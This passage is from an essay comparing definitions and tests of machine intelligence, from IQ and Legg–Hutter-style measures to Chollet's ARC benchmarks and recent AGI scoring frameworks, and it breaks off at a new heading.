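IQ test questions could be selected by their *g loading*, which is their correlation with Spearman's general factor, g. In people, arithmetic has a fairly low loading and completing a series has a high one, so a program that can only do arithmetic would get little credit. But a program that completes series would get a lot, and Sanghi and Dowe had shown that this is also easy to program. A g loading describes how scores vary together across a population of people, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that machines have no comparable population. There is no average machine, and someone can deliberately write a program that solves the hard questions and fails the easy ones. It is not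 clear that machines have a g factor at all.

A test derived from a formal definition can have the same problem as IQ tests. Hernández-Orallo helped design one in the 1990s, the *C-test*, which uses a computable relative of Kolmogorov complexity to measure the difficulty of its sequence puzzles. One of its easier items is "a, d, g, j", and the answer is "m". Human scores on the C-test correlated strongly with IQ scores, which seemed to confirm that the mathematics had captured something about intelligence. Yet Sanghi and Dowe's program can score slightly better than humans on this test too. Since the C-test misclassifies the program despite having an exact theory of difficulty, the trouble with IQ tests was not only that psychologists had chosen the questions by experience.

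The C-test result also shows the limits of checking a test only on people. People who are good at sequences tend to be good at many other things, so a test of sequences can indicate a much wider range of abilities in them. But a programmer can easily write a program that is good at sequences and lacks those other abilities.

### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

The other test of 2011 stays closer to Legg and Hutter's formula. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, generate environments by writing random programs in BF, a programming language with only eight symbols. They add symbols at random until the program ends. Any particular long program is then less likely to turn up than a short one, so simpler environments automatically get more weight and nobody has to calculate their complexity. The agent's *Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient*,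 or AIQ, is its average reward over the sample:

AIQ(π) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N,

where R₁ is the reward that π earns in the first environment, and so on up to the Nth.

Some random programs never stop running, and no general method can identify them all in advance. Legg and Veness allow each environment 1,000 steps of computation per turn and discard any that needs more. They also run every environment twice, the second time with gains and losses reversed, so that an agent acting at random scores zero.

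They tested six agents, most of them in 10,000 sampled environments. When each environment lasted 100,000 turns, the agents ranked "in the order that we would expect". From lowest to highest, they were a random agent, a program that learns which action brings the most reward but ignores what it observes, Q-learning, two refinements of Q-learning, and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation to AIXI. In shorter environments MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learns slowly, while the others kept their order.

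This apparent success for the objective approach came from an easy check. The first refinement of Q-learning includes ordinary Q-learning as a special case, and Legg and Veness searched for each learning program's best settings. Apart from sampling error, the refinement could therefore hardly score lower than ordinary Q-learning on any test of this type, good or bad. That gives the expected order a basis beyond opinion, but it also makes the result weak evidence that the test measures intelligence.

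In a more informative experiment, they increased the number of possible futures MC-AIXI examines before each move, and its score rose consistently. This is evidence that the test works, and it doesn't require comparing two very different agents. We only have to accept that an agent plans better when it does more planning.

Legg and Veness write that an experiment can confirm only that the theory behaves as expected when someone approximates it, not that a test of intelligence is correct. They were somewhat reassured that BF was the first reference machine they tried, and that small changes to it made no qualitative difference.

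A later replication, Vadinský's *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018), obtained results close to the originals for the simpler learning programs but not for MC-AIXI. Changing the number of available actions also had some effect, contrary to Legg and Veness. Vadinský considers the test reliable on the whole, but sensitive to its settings and possibly not complex enough.

In *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, Vadinský and Zeman (2024) then tested two programs that learn with neural networks. With enough training, the programs' highest scores were comparable to Q-learning's, but scores differed greatly when training was short. Vadinský and Zeman take these findings as a sign that the test is useful, partly because the differences in learning speed agree with earlier research.

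In 2011 researchers treated a tie with Q-learning as evidence against a test, but here such a tie didn't harm the test's reputation. Most people have a firm opinion about how Q-learning compares with a lecturer, but hardly anyone has one about how it compares with another learning program. A test that ranks only programs therefore can't easily contradict common sense.

None of these AIQ experiments included people. Legg and Veness looked through some of their environments and found that many with programs about 30 symbols long "seemed quite incomprehensible". If people can't understand them either, they might well score below Q-learning, and the argument of 2011 would start again. Legg and Veness suspect that the earlier tie occurred because the environments had a simple random structure, which suits algorithms better than people. The same explanation would apply to a low human score on AIQ.

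### IQ scores for language models

Language models have removed the easiest objections to giving IQ tests to machines. They accept questions in ordinary wording, so nobody has to retype "wi..nt", and they can attempt the odd-one-out, direction and code questions that Sanghi and Dowe's program skipped. But a good score is harder to interpret than it was in 2003. Everyone could agree that a 960-line program wasn't as intelligent as a person, so its score was evidence against the test. People don't agree about language models, so one person can take a high score as evidence of the model's intelligence and another as further evidence that the test fails.

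MIT Technology Review (2015), reporting on an AI system that had matched a four-year-old's IQ score, explains that test designers need separate questions and a separate comparison group for each age. The system's score therefore compares it with four-year-olds, on questions written for them. We can safely assume that a child with that score also recognises faces, remembers yesterday and can learn a new game. The score doesn't measure these abilities, but we infer them because the test-taker is a child.

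IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes IQ as a summary of performance on partly related tasks, including memory, logic and vocabulary. In people from high-income countries, IQ often predicts academic and other important outcomes. Researchers established this by following people, so it may not hold for a language model. If the model read the questions or very similar ones during training, part of its score also reflects recall, where a person's would reflect reasoning.

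New questions would solve the problem of leaked questions, but Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's point about populations is harder to overcome. An IQ of 120 means that a language model answered as many questions correctly as a person in roughly the top tenth of the population. This is a valid comparison with people, but it uses a human yardstick. To treat the score as a measure of the model's general intelligence, we need evidence that models with higher scores also do better at unrelated work. Researchers can collect that evidence without asking anyone whether a model is intelligent, but they would have to use tasks that neither the test nor the training data has covered. Newer puzzle benchmarks such as ARC-AGI are based on the same idea.

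## Defining intelligence by learning or mechanism

Universal intelligence and the tests derived from it depend only on what an agent does. If a lookup-table machine always replies as a person would, it has the same policy as the person and therefore the same score. Anyone who finds that absurd needs a definition that also depends on how the agent produces its behaviour or how it acquired the ability to do so.

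### A machine that stores every conversation

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) sets out to refute every purely behavioural definition of intelligence, starting by making the opposing view as strong as possible. The version Block settles on defines intelligence in conversation as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. It needs no judge, because he assumes for the sake of argument that someone can define "sensible" without mentioning intelligence. He specifies a capacity so that the definition still covers intelligent people who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid. The definition also avoids the usual objection to defining mental states by behaviour, which is that an actor can behave exactly like someone in pain without feeling any. It is hard to see how an unintelligent person could pretend perfectly to be intelligent.

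Block then describes a machine that does so.

1. Consider every sequence of sentences that someone could type within an hour. The number is enormous but finite, because there are only so many words and so much time.
2. A large team picks out the sequences in which every second sentence is a sensible thing to say at that point, and records them all.
3. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the recorded sequences that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
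4. The interrogator answers with C. The machine finds the sequences that begin with A, B, C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues like this until the hour is up.

The team might choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. The machine then has the capacity the definition requires, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and stored it. Block compares the machine to a man who seems brilliant at chess until we learn that he is playing two grandmasters at once and copying each one's moves against the other.

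Block says that if people designed a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own although our parents produced us. He also allows that Martians could have quite different mental mechanisms from ours and still be intelligent. He excludes only some mechanisms, and concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it.

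He doesn't define the missing ingredient, which he calls "richness", but suggests that it may have to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving. He argues that a counterexample doesn't need more than this. If a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject it without having a better one. That is fair, but it means his argument relies on the commonsense ranking, since we reject the definition because nearly everyone agrees about the machine.

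### Whether the machine's size matters

Block estimates the size of the table from a figure by the psychologist George Miller, who put the number of grammatical twenty-word sentences at about 10³⁰. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense and an hour's conversation has a hundred sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible sequences. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even if each atom could store a whole sequence, there would be enough atoms for all the five-sentence conversations but not for all the six-sentence ones.

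The computer scientist Stuart Shieber has replied that no such machine could fit in the universe, so a real machine that passes the test must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. Passing is therefore still evidence of intelligence. This is compatible with Block's view that a definition of intelligence has to hold even in universes unlike ours, because Shieber's argument is about what we can infer from a pass rather than what the word means.

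Block also suggests that the machine could be made smaller by storing only one reply to each remark, keeping to the 850 words of Basic English, or combining a modest table with tricks like ELIZA's. Shieber's argument doesn't rule out a small machine of this last kind. Whether one could last an hour against an alert interrogator is an empirical question, but ELIZA's score of 23% in five-minute conversations in 2025 gives little reason to expect it.

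Someone might repair the behavioural definition by requiring that the machine avoid exponential growth in the resources it needs as the conversation gets longer. Block replies that this abandons behaviour as the only standard, because it sets a condition on the processing. The condition might also exclude humans, since our brains may only postpone this growth for long enough to get by.

Block describes another machine that would still count as intelligent under the repair. It predicts what you would type by calculating the movements of every particle in your body. Running it for longer just means solving the same equations again, so there need be no combinatorial explosion. Block thinks it isn't intelligent either, because it is only calculating trajectories in order to mimic you. This verdict is much less secure than the one about the table, because a complete simulation of your particles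 reproduces every step by which your brain reasons and learns. It is hard to say which part of the richness Block requires is missing.

### A table made from a mind

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, traces the lookup-table argument to a passing remark by McCarthy in 1956. He observes that almost everyone who hears the argument accepts it, but he does not. He objects in particular to the assumption that people had to think up all the replies.

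Suppose cognitive scientists write a program that models a human mind well enough to hold a conversation. Programmers often speed up a program by working out some results in advance and storing them, for instance by replacing the instruction "multiply 3 by 4" with "12". If automatic rules did this to the whole mind program, for every possible hour of input, they would produce Block's table without anyone having to invent a reply. The table would also need to include the right pauses, because Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

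McDermott argues that such a table is just an optimised version of the mind program, so we should credit it with any mental states we would credit to the original. The table would have the same intelligence but a shorter life. He concludes only that we can't dismiss the table's intelligence without considering it.

The argument weakens Block's complaint that all the wit belongs to the programmers. But the table's puns still come from the runs of the mind program that filled it. We could say that the thinking happened during those runs and that the table only repeats the results, as the man in the chess example repeats the grandmasters' moves. McDermott would presumably answer that the table, unlike a recording, covers everything the interrogator might have said.

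Harder tasks can't settle this, because the table can learn, judged by its behaviour. If the interrogator teaches it an invented word in the fifth minute, it will use the word correctly in the fiftieth, since each reply depends on the entire conversation so far. A definition in terms of learning therefore excludes the table only if the definition also depends on what the machine contained before the conversation began.

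### Efficiency in acquiring skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine, because its developers can raise that skill as much as they like by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given how much it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far it had to generalise.

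Chollet distinguishes a learning system from the *skill program* it produces for a task. For example, a training algorithm that learns to play video games is a learning system, and the finished network that plays one of them is a skill program. On this view, a fixed chess program is the product of a person's or another system's intelligence and has no intelligence of its own.

The *scope* of a system is the set of tasks that have some value and that the system could learn to do well enough. The other terms use Kolmogorov complexity, which Chollet writes as H. Let S be the shortest program that does the task well enough when the real test comes, and T the shortest program that does perfectly in practice. The *generalisation difficulty* of the task is

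GD = H(S | T) / H(S),

where H(S | T) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when given T. If the best practice program also passes the test, GD is roughly zero. In one of Chollet's examples, a learner sees two labelled points on a line, "false" at −0.75 and "true" at 0.15. The rule "true if above zero" fits both, but fails when the next point, −0.1, turns out to be true. A learner that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right, though that method takes longer to write down. The simplest rule that fits the past can therefore leave a learner badly prepared.

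A system's *priors* for the task are

P = (H(S) − H(S | initial system)) / H(S).

If S is 1,000 bits long, and someone who already had the untrained system could write S with 200 more bits, P is 0.8. *Experience* is the amount of information received in training that is relevant to the task and new to the system. If two systems start with similar priors and have similar practice on unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent.

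If intelligence is defined by learning, the lookup-table machine is not intelligent, as Block argued. Its table contains everything it will ever say from the start, so its priors are as high as they can be and it has nothing to learn. It doesn't learn the invented word either, because the correct use was already in the table.

By this measure, a five-year-old who learns a new game as well as an adult who has played dozens of similar ones may count as the more intelligent of the two, because the child has turned less knowledge into the same skill. That fits the view that children merely know less than adults. It conflicts with the commonsense ranking of adults above children if that ranking concerns what people can do now.

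### A human baseline, openly chosen

Chollet accepts that this measure depends on people, writing that "an anthropocentric frame of reference is not only legitimate, it is necessary", and he rejects Legg and Hutter's universal scale. In his view, human minds are general only in the way that human bodies are. People evolved to run on the savanna and can also swim and climb mountains, but they can't survive on most planets. Similarly, people are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but when asked for the *longest* route, they did worse than one of the simplest possible rules. They handle two-dimensional puzzles well, three-dimensional ones less well, and four-dimensional ones hardly at all.

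In Chollet's formal definition, people's preferences affect the value of each task and the level of skill that counts as enough. He calls both subjective. To measure human-like intelligence, he would give high value to tasks that matter to people and none to tasks irrelevant to human experience.

The baseline for priors is human too. He takes it from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology on which infants are born with four sets of assumptions:

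- The world contains solid objects that persist and act on each other by contact.
- Some objects are agents that pursue goals efficiently.
- Small numbers of things can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Things have distances, directions, insides and outsides.

Chollet argues that a fair test should assume these and nothing that people learn later, such as language or the meaning of an arrow. Psychologists have not established the exact list, so he expects tests to change as they find out more.

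This baseline is human, but that doesn't make the definition circular, because psychologists can find out what infants expect of a moving ball without deciding who is intelligent. Chollet also thinks that humans share much of this knowledge with other animals, so the baseline is less narrow than it sounds. But a creature that evolved without solid objects around it would start at a disadvantage, as would a program with fewer built-in assumptions. Chollet accepts this and doesn't present his definition as the only correct one.

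### Puzzles for first-time players

Chollet designed a benchmark on these principles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In its early versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games. Players get no instructions and must discover the aim as well as the rules.

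According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people solved all 135 games without any preparation, while every leading model scored below 1%. The score for each level is

(human actions / AI actions)², with a maximum of 1.

The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that player needed 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model scores 1%. A model that solved every level with about 26% more actions than the human player would score 62.7%, so that score doesn't mean that a model solved 62.7% of the levels.

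The scoring needs no panel of judges, though the second-best human sets the standard. Counting actions rewards learning from little experience, as Chollet's definition requires, but it ignores how long a model computes between moves. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* therefore shows the cost of each run beside its score, because ARC Prize considers efficient problem-solving part of intelligence.

### One model, two scores

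A language model needs a *harness* to play a game. This is the software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and controls what it remembers. Programmers can also put knowledge into the harness. In a test with Duke University that The Decoder describes, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game it had a hand-made harness for, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The knowledge in the hand-made harness served as what Chollet calls priors.

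The dispute over another model is harder to judge. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that agents do best when they remember what they have done. The company turned on one setting that keeps the model's reasoning from one step to the next and another that summarises old material instead of cutting it off. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the new score as 38.3%.

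That put it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2%, although it had been far behind in the official scores. Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that testers may not use harnesses made for the benchmark, but may use general settings available to every customer if they report them clearly. He conceded that comparing companies that use different settings raises a fairness problem.

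The gap was clearer with the next model, GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, reports a score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The score was 99.9% with a Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. EconoTimes (2026) still reported both figures at the end of October.

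Both scores are objective in that anyone with access could repeat the run and count the moves. But the testers had to choose what counts as part of the model, the same point Abel and colleagues made about the stick in someone's hand. If the model's memory features are part of it, as a person's memory is, 99.9% is the better measure of what it can do. If they are equipment, like a notebook that only some candidates may bring to an exam, the Standard score is fairer for comparing models. The reversal between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resembles the effect of changing the reference machine for universal intelligence, except that here people can give practical reasons for preferring one setup.

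A further weakness of a high ARC-AGI-3 score, by Chollet's own standard, is that it measures a model's skill but not how efficiently the model acquired it. Outsiders don't know how much relevant experience a commercial model has had, and Opus 5 was developed after the format of the games became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved far less over the previous version on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional game before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. These results would fit training on similar puzzles, though they don't show that Anthropic trained on the test itself.

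### Adapting with too little knowledge and time

Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* defines intelligence as the ability of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has limited computing power, has to respond in time, and must be open to problems nobody prepared it for.

An ordinary chess program fails the condition about adapting, because it plays its thousandth game just as it played its first. It does lack resources, since no computer can examine every possible game. AIXI adapts, because it learns from everything it observes, but it fails the condition about limited resources. It needs unlimited computation and so never has to decide what to leave out. The agent with the highest possible universal intelligence is therefore not intelligent in Wang's sense. The lookup-table machine also fails,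 because it has a prepared answer to every question and so never lacks knowledge.

One objection, published in 2020 in an exchange about the definition, was that it gives too little weight to success at tasks, and so handles experts and animals badly. People would count the judgement of a surgeon with thirty years' practice as a sign of intelligence, even if the surgeon had largely stopped learning new techniques and however that judgement changed later. Many animals also do impressive things that they were born able to do.

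A defender can answer that expertise comes from earlier adaptation, and inborn skills from adaptation by evolution. This keeps intelligence separate from skill, as Chollet does. But it leaves no way to compare two systems that both adapt under pressure when one ends up solving its problems and the other doesn't. To say that the first has adapted *better*, we need to know what counts as success for it, which brings back the difficulty of identifying goals. The definition therefore separates the things in the test battery that adapt from those that don't quite well, but it is much less help in ranking the ones that adapt, such as placing a dog below a child.

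### Intelligence per bit

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, offers a number instead, and it depends on neither learning nor goals. The *intelligence density* of a system S is

I(S) = log N(S) / C(S).

C is the length of a complete description of the system, such as its program or the weights of its neural network. N is the number of independent outputs it can give to different inputs. Two outputs o and o′ are independent if knowing one barely helps to describe the other, so that K(o | o′) ≈ K(o) and K(o′ | o) ≈ K(o′).

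Choi cares less about the size of I at any moment than about how it changes. A system *knows* a domain if I grows without limit as the domain gets bigger, which happens when C stays fixed while N keeps increasing. The school method of multiplication takes about 800 bits to describe, including the table of single-digit products. There are about 10²ⁿ pairs of n-digit numbers, so I is about 6.6n/800. That is 0.08 for ten-digit numbers and 8 for thousand-digit numbers, and I has no upper limit. A system that stores every answer, which Choi calls memorising, needs a longer description for each addition to the domain, so its I falls towards zero.

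Block's machine memorises its replies. Choi calculates that a table of replies to every 100-word conversation, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, would have a density of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. The same point can be used to reply to McDermott. His optimisation turns a mind program into a table that preserves its behaviour for an hour, but it replaces a description of manageable length with one larger than the universe. If intelligence consists in getting many different outputs from a short description, the program loses its intelligence when it is converted into a table.

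The rest of the ranking is a problem for the definition. Choi puts the human brain at about 10¹⁴ bits, so its density for ten-digit multiplication is under a trillionth. A single logic gate gets 0.25, which ranks it above a person. Choi says that covering many domains lowers the density in any one of them, and that knowing is the real criterion. But a chess engine, a language model, a human being and the school method of multiplication all meet that criterion in their domains, so it doesn't rank a person above a method for multiplying.

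A program that types back whatever anyone types scores even higher, because it needs a shorter description than multiplication does and different inputs give it unlimited independent outputs. It does the same thing as the photocopier, which counted as perfectly intelligent under Ng's definition. Choi could correctly object that the program knows only copying, but we would then need a reason to treat multiplication as the more important domain, and the formula doesn't contain one.

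### Who decides what is correct

The formula does not require the outputs to be correct. Choi regards this as a strength because it makes the measure independent of observers, and describes a system that generalises widely but gives wrong answers as badly calibrated, not unintelligent. However, this creates a problem with a source of truly random outputs, which technically meets the criterion because its outputs are independent of each other. Choi appeals to correctness to exclude it.

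The rules of arithmetic determine which outputs are correct, but in Choi's account, a conversational response is correct relative to an evaluator's judgement. The definition therefore still depends on human judges for conversation, the domain that matters most for language models. This doesn't make it circular, because the judges don't have to decide whether the system is intelligent. But they do have to decide whether its answers are good, as Block's team of programmers had to decide which replies were sensible.

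In practice, someone also has to judge whether two outputs are independent. A file-compression program would treat "a lovely dog" and "an adorable dog" as nearly the same output, while a poet may hear two distinct thoughts. Choi answers that Kolmogorov complexity settles the matter in principle, as the verdict of an ideal interrogator. But no one can compute it, so actual counts of N would depend on who is counting. Someone also has to choose the level of description, because describing a brain molecule by molecule gives a different C from describing it synapse by synapse.

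Choi proposes testing the definition by measuring I for a range of systems and comparing the results with human judgements of intelligence. That would be the same check as the commonsense ranking, and the logic gate example suggests how closely the density figures would match those judgements.

### Prediction and benefit

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) uses Carnap's four requirements to compare six earlier definitions, then proposes a seventh, which defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". Chen states this definition in words, but we can break it into three conditions.

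- *Spontaneous prediction*: the system can simulate what would happen without waiting for something to trigger it, and revises its expectations as it learns more.
- *Reactive prediction*: it can also respond quickly by recognising patterns, as someone does who jumps out of the way of a truck.
- *Gainability*: it can think of possible actions, judge how good their results would be, and so profit from its predictions.

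The definition includes gainability because prediction alone seems insufficient for intelligence. Weather-forecasting systems predict well, but most people don't call them intelligent. Someone who foresees rain and leaves their umbrella at home has predicted as well as someone who takes it, but hasn't used the prediction.

Chen admits that judging benefit involves the observer's opinions. When an animal licks a wound, an observer who thinks licking helps wounds heal will call the behaviour intelligent, but one who thinks it causes infection won't. Chen defends this by arguing that the everyday concept of intelligence is already partly subjective, because it depends on beliefs and desires.

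The defence conflates whether licking helps with what the animal wants. Whether licking helps is a medical question, whose answer doesn't depend on the observer's opinion. What the animal wants is a fact about the animal, if it is a fact at all, and a definition can depend on an agent's desires without depending on an onlooker's. The observer is harder to remove when it is unclear whether the agent wants anything. Chen suggests testing a laundry robot by simulating the weather, asking the robot when to hang out the washing and bring it in, and then measuring how wet the clothes are. In this test, the examiner has decided that dry clothes are the benefit.

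Taken literally, the definition would make an adult more intelligent for receiving ten billion dollars, because the money would let them profit from many more predictions and put many more actions within reach. In one of Chen's examples, two people foresee a good olive harvest. One plans to buy cheaper oil later, while the other reserves oil presses and makes a fortune renting them out. Chen takes the second plan as a sign of greater intelligence, but it also needs money. Comparing people who have the same resources would solve this problem, as it did for optimisation power.

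### The rest of the battery

The table shows how each definition would most likely classify the cases in the battery on which the definitions disagree. Most entries are inferences from the definitions' wording.

| Case | Efficient skill acquisition | Adaptation under scarcity | Intelligence density | Prediction and benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | None | None | Near zero | None |
| Thermostat | None, since it learns nothing | None | Computes but doesn't know | None |
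| Natural selection | Very low, since it needs vast experience | Possibly intelligent | Possibly knows its domain | None, since it foresees nothing |
| Lookup-table machine | None | None | Near zero | None of its own |
| Fixed chess program | None | None | Knows chess | Unclear |
| Dog and adult | Adult higher on tasks people value | No clear ranking | No clear ranking | Adult higher |
| Adult given ten billion dollars | No change | No change | No change | Higher |
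| Current language model | Depends on how much its training counts | Depends on whether it changes with use | Knows several domains | Not intelligent |

Natural selection comes close to meeting Wang's conditions, because populations adapt to a steady supply of new problems with limited resources and no advance knowledge, unless we deny that it is a single system that processes information. It also applies a short rule repeatedly to produce an endless variety of organisms, which is roughly what Choi requires. Chollet's measure handles this case better, because it gives a lower score to learners that need more experience.

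The chess program's last entry is unclear. The program predicts the results of its moves and chooses the ones it rates highest, and Chen uses skilled chess players to illustrate the definition. But whether the program qualifies depends on whether winning benefits the program itself, and the definition gives no way to determine that.

Chen argued in January 2026 that the AI agents now used in business aren't intelligent because they lack spontaneous prediction or any benefit of their own. If Chen meant that these systems couldn't explore an unfamiliar situation, form a plan and revise it, the ARC-AGI-3 results later that year count against the claim, since the games require all of these. If Chen's only reason is that the systems have no benefit of their own, no game score could count against the claim, and Chen would have to say what observation could.

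## How AGI researchers respond and how to choose among the responses

Every definition tried so far either depends on a human choice at some point or ranks some things in ways few people would accept. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) researchers still need to say what they are trying to build and how close they are to it. Some openly compare machines with people. Others leave the decision to experts, deny that intelligence is a single quantity, or drop the word "intelligence" and name the particular ability they mean.

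### Comparing machines with people openly

Only some early definitions of AGI mentioned human beings. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival or surpass the human brain and can do almost any work that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later devised universal intelligence with Hutter, independently suggested the term in 2001 as the title of a book. The book described AGI as able to solve complex problems in many contexts and to learn to solve new ones, without comparing it to people.

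Most recent definitions follow Gubrud. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and level of its mental abilities. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of test results by looking for groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. One version of the theory has sixteen broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. Each of the remaining ten counts for a tenth of the total score.

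| Ability (10 points each) | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, everyday facts | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Algebra, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Keeping track of a changing list | 2 | 4 |
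| Long-term memory storage | Learning something and still knowing it later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Finding what is missing from a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Recognising speech and rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reacting, reading and calculating quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

A system counts as AGI only if it scores 100. No ability can earn more than ten points, so a model that calculates a million times faster than any human gets no extra credit to make up for a poor memory. This fits the common view of chess programs and calculators, which would earn only a few points however well they performed their one task.

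The best argument for this approach is that human adults are the only example of general intelligence that everyone accepts, and psychologists already have tests that measure their abilities separately. The definition also isn't circular, because we can identify well-educated adults without deciding how intelligent they are, and an examiner can check whether someone has repeated a rhythm correctly without a theory of intelligence.

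The examiners do need some judgement, though. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so that examiners can switch to new tests if a company has trained its model on the old ones. An examiner then has to decide whether a model has really mastered a task. Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to publish different scores, and leave readers to decide whether an examiner's judgement was reasonable.

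They also acknowledge that equal weights are only one reasonable choice, and that the total can hide a serious weakness. A model could score 90 and still be unable to remember anything new. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages that penalise weaknesses more or less severely. The usual formula for such a family is

AGIₚ = ((a₁ᵖ + a₂ᵖ + … + a₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p),

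where each a is the score for one ability as a fraction of full marks. With p = 1, this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57% and GPT-4 gets 27%. With p = ½, they get about 49% and 15%. As p approaches 0, both scores fall to zero, because both models have a zero for memory storage, and the large difference between them disappears. The right value of p depends on how far a strength in one area can compensate for a weakness in another. The scores themselves don't tell us that.

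Some people whom nobody would call less intelligent could not get full marks either. A deaf professor, for example, would lose most of the ten points for auditory processing. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100 represents a highly proficient person, not just anyone with a degree. That is consistent, but it means the total measures a wide range of useful abilities, not only what people mean by intelligence.

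### Levels and profiles

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, compares machines with a range of people instead of one ideal adult. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) gives its main thresholds: an "Emerging" system performs about as well as an unskilled person or slightly better, a "Competent" one matches at least half of skilled adults, an "Expert" one at least 90%, and a "Virtuoso" one at least 99%. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaGo is a Virtuoso at the narrow task of Go, while the leading language models of around 2024 were only Emerging AGI.

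Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), object to treating generality as all or nothing. They propose five degrees of it, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. A system at the fourth degree can operate across the majority of human cognitive domains. This is an improvement, but someone still has to decide how to count domains. If law is one domain and each branch of mathematics is a separate one, mathematical ability will count for much more than legal ability.

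It also matters which people a program is compared with. A program that translates Finnish into Japanese badly still does better than most adults, who can't do it at all, but worse than nearly everyone who does it professionally.

Burnell and colleagues published Google DeepMind's more detailed successor in March 2026. It has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Problem solving and social cognition, which combine the others, bring the number to ten. Burnell and colleagues propose three steps:

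1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty, using questions that its developers have not seen.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.
3. Work out what percentage of those adults the system outperforms on each faculty, and report the ten figures as a profile.

A system that beats the median person on nine faculties but not on the tenth therefore has a visible weakness, which an average score could have hidden. Burnell and colleagues think such a system would probably struggle with some real tasks, but say researchers still need to establish how each faculty relates to practical performance. Good tests are also scarce for several faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition.

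The two lists of ten are quite different. Hendrycks and colleagues count speed as a tenth of general intelligence, while Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because it also depends on hardware and network connections. Burnell and colleagues treat social cognition as a separate faculty, while Hendrycks and colleagues spread it across knowledge, vision and reasoning. Research into human minds evidently doesn't determine a single correct list, since both groups drew on it and produced different ones.

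Percentile profiles would also barely distinguish a dog from a bacterium, because both would score below almost every adult on most of these faculties. This matters little to someone building an AI system to do human work, but it makes comparison with humans a poor definition of intelligence in general.

### Leaving the verdict to experts

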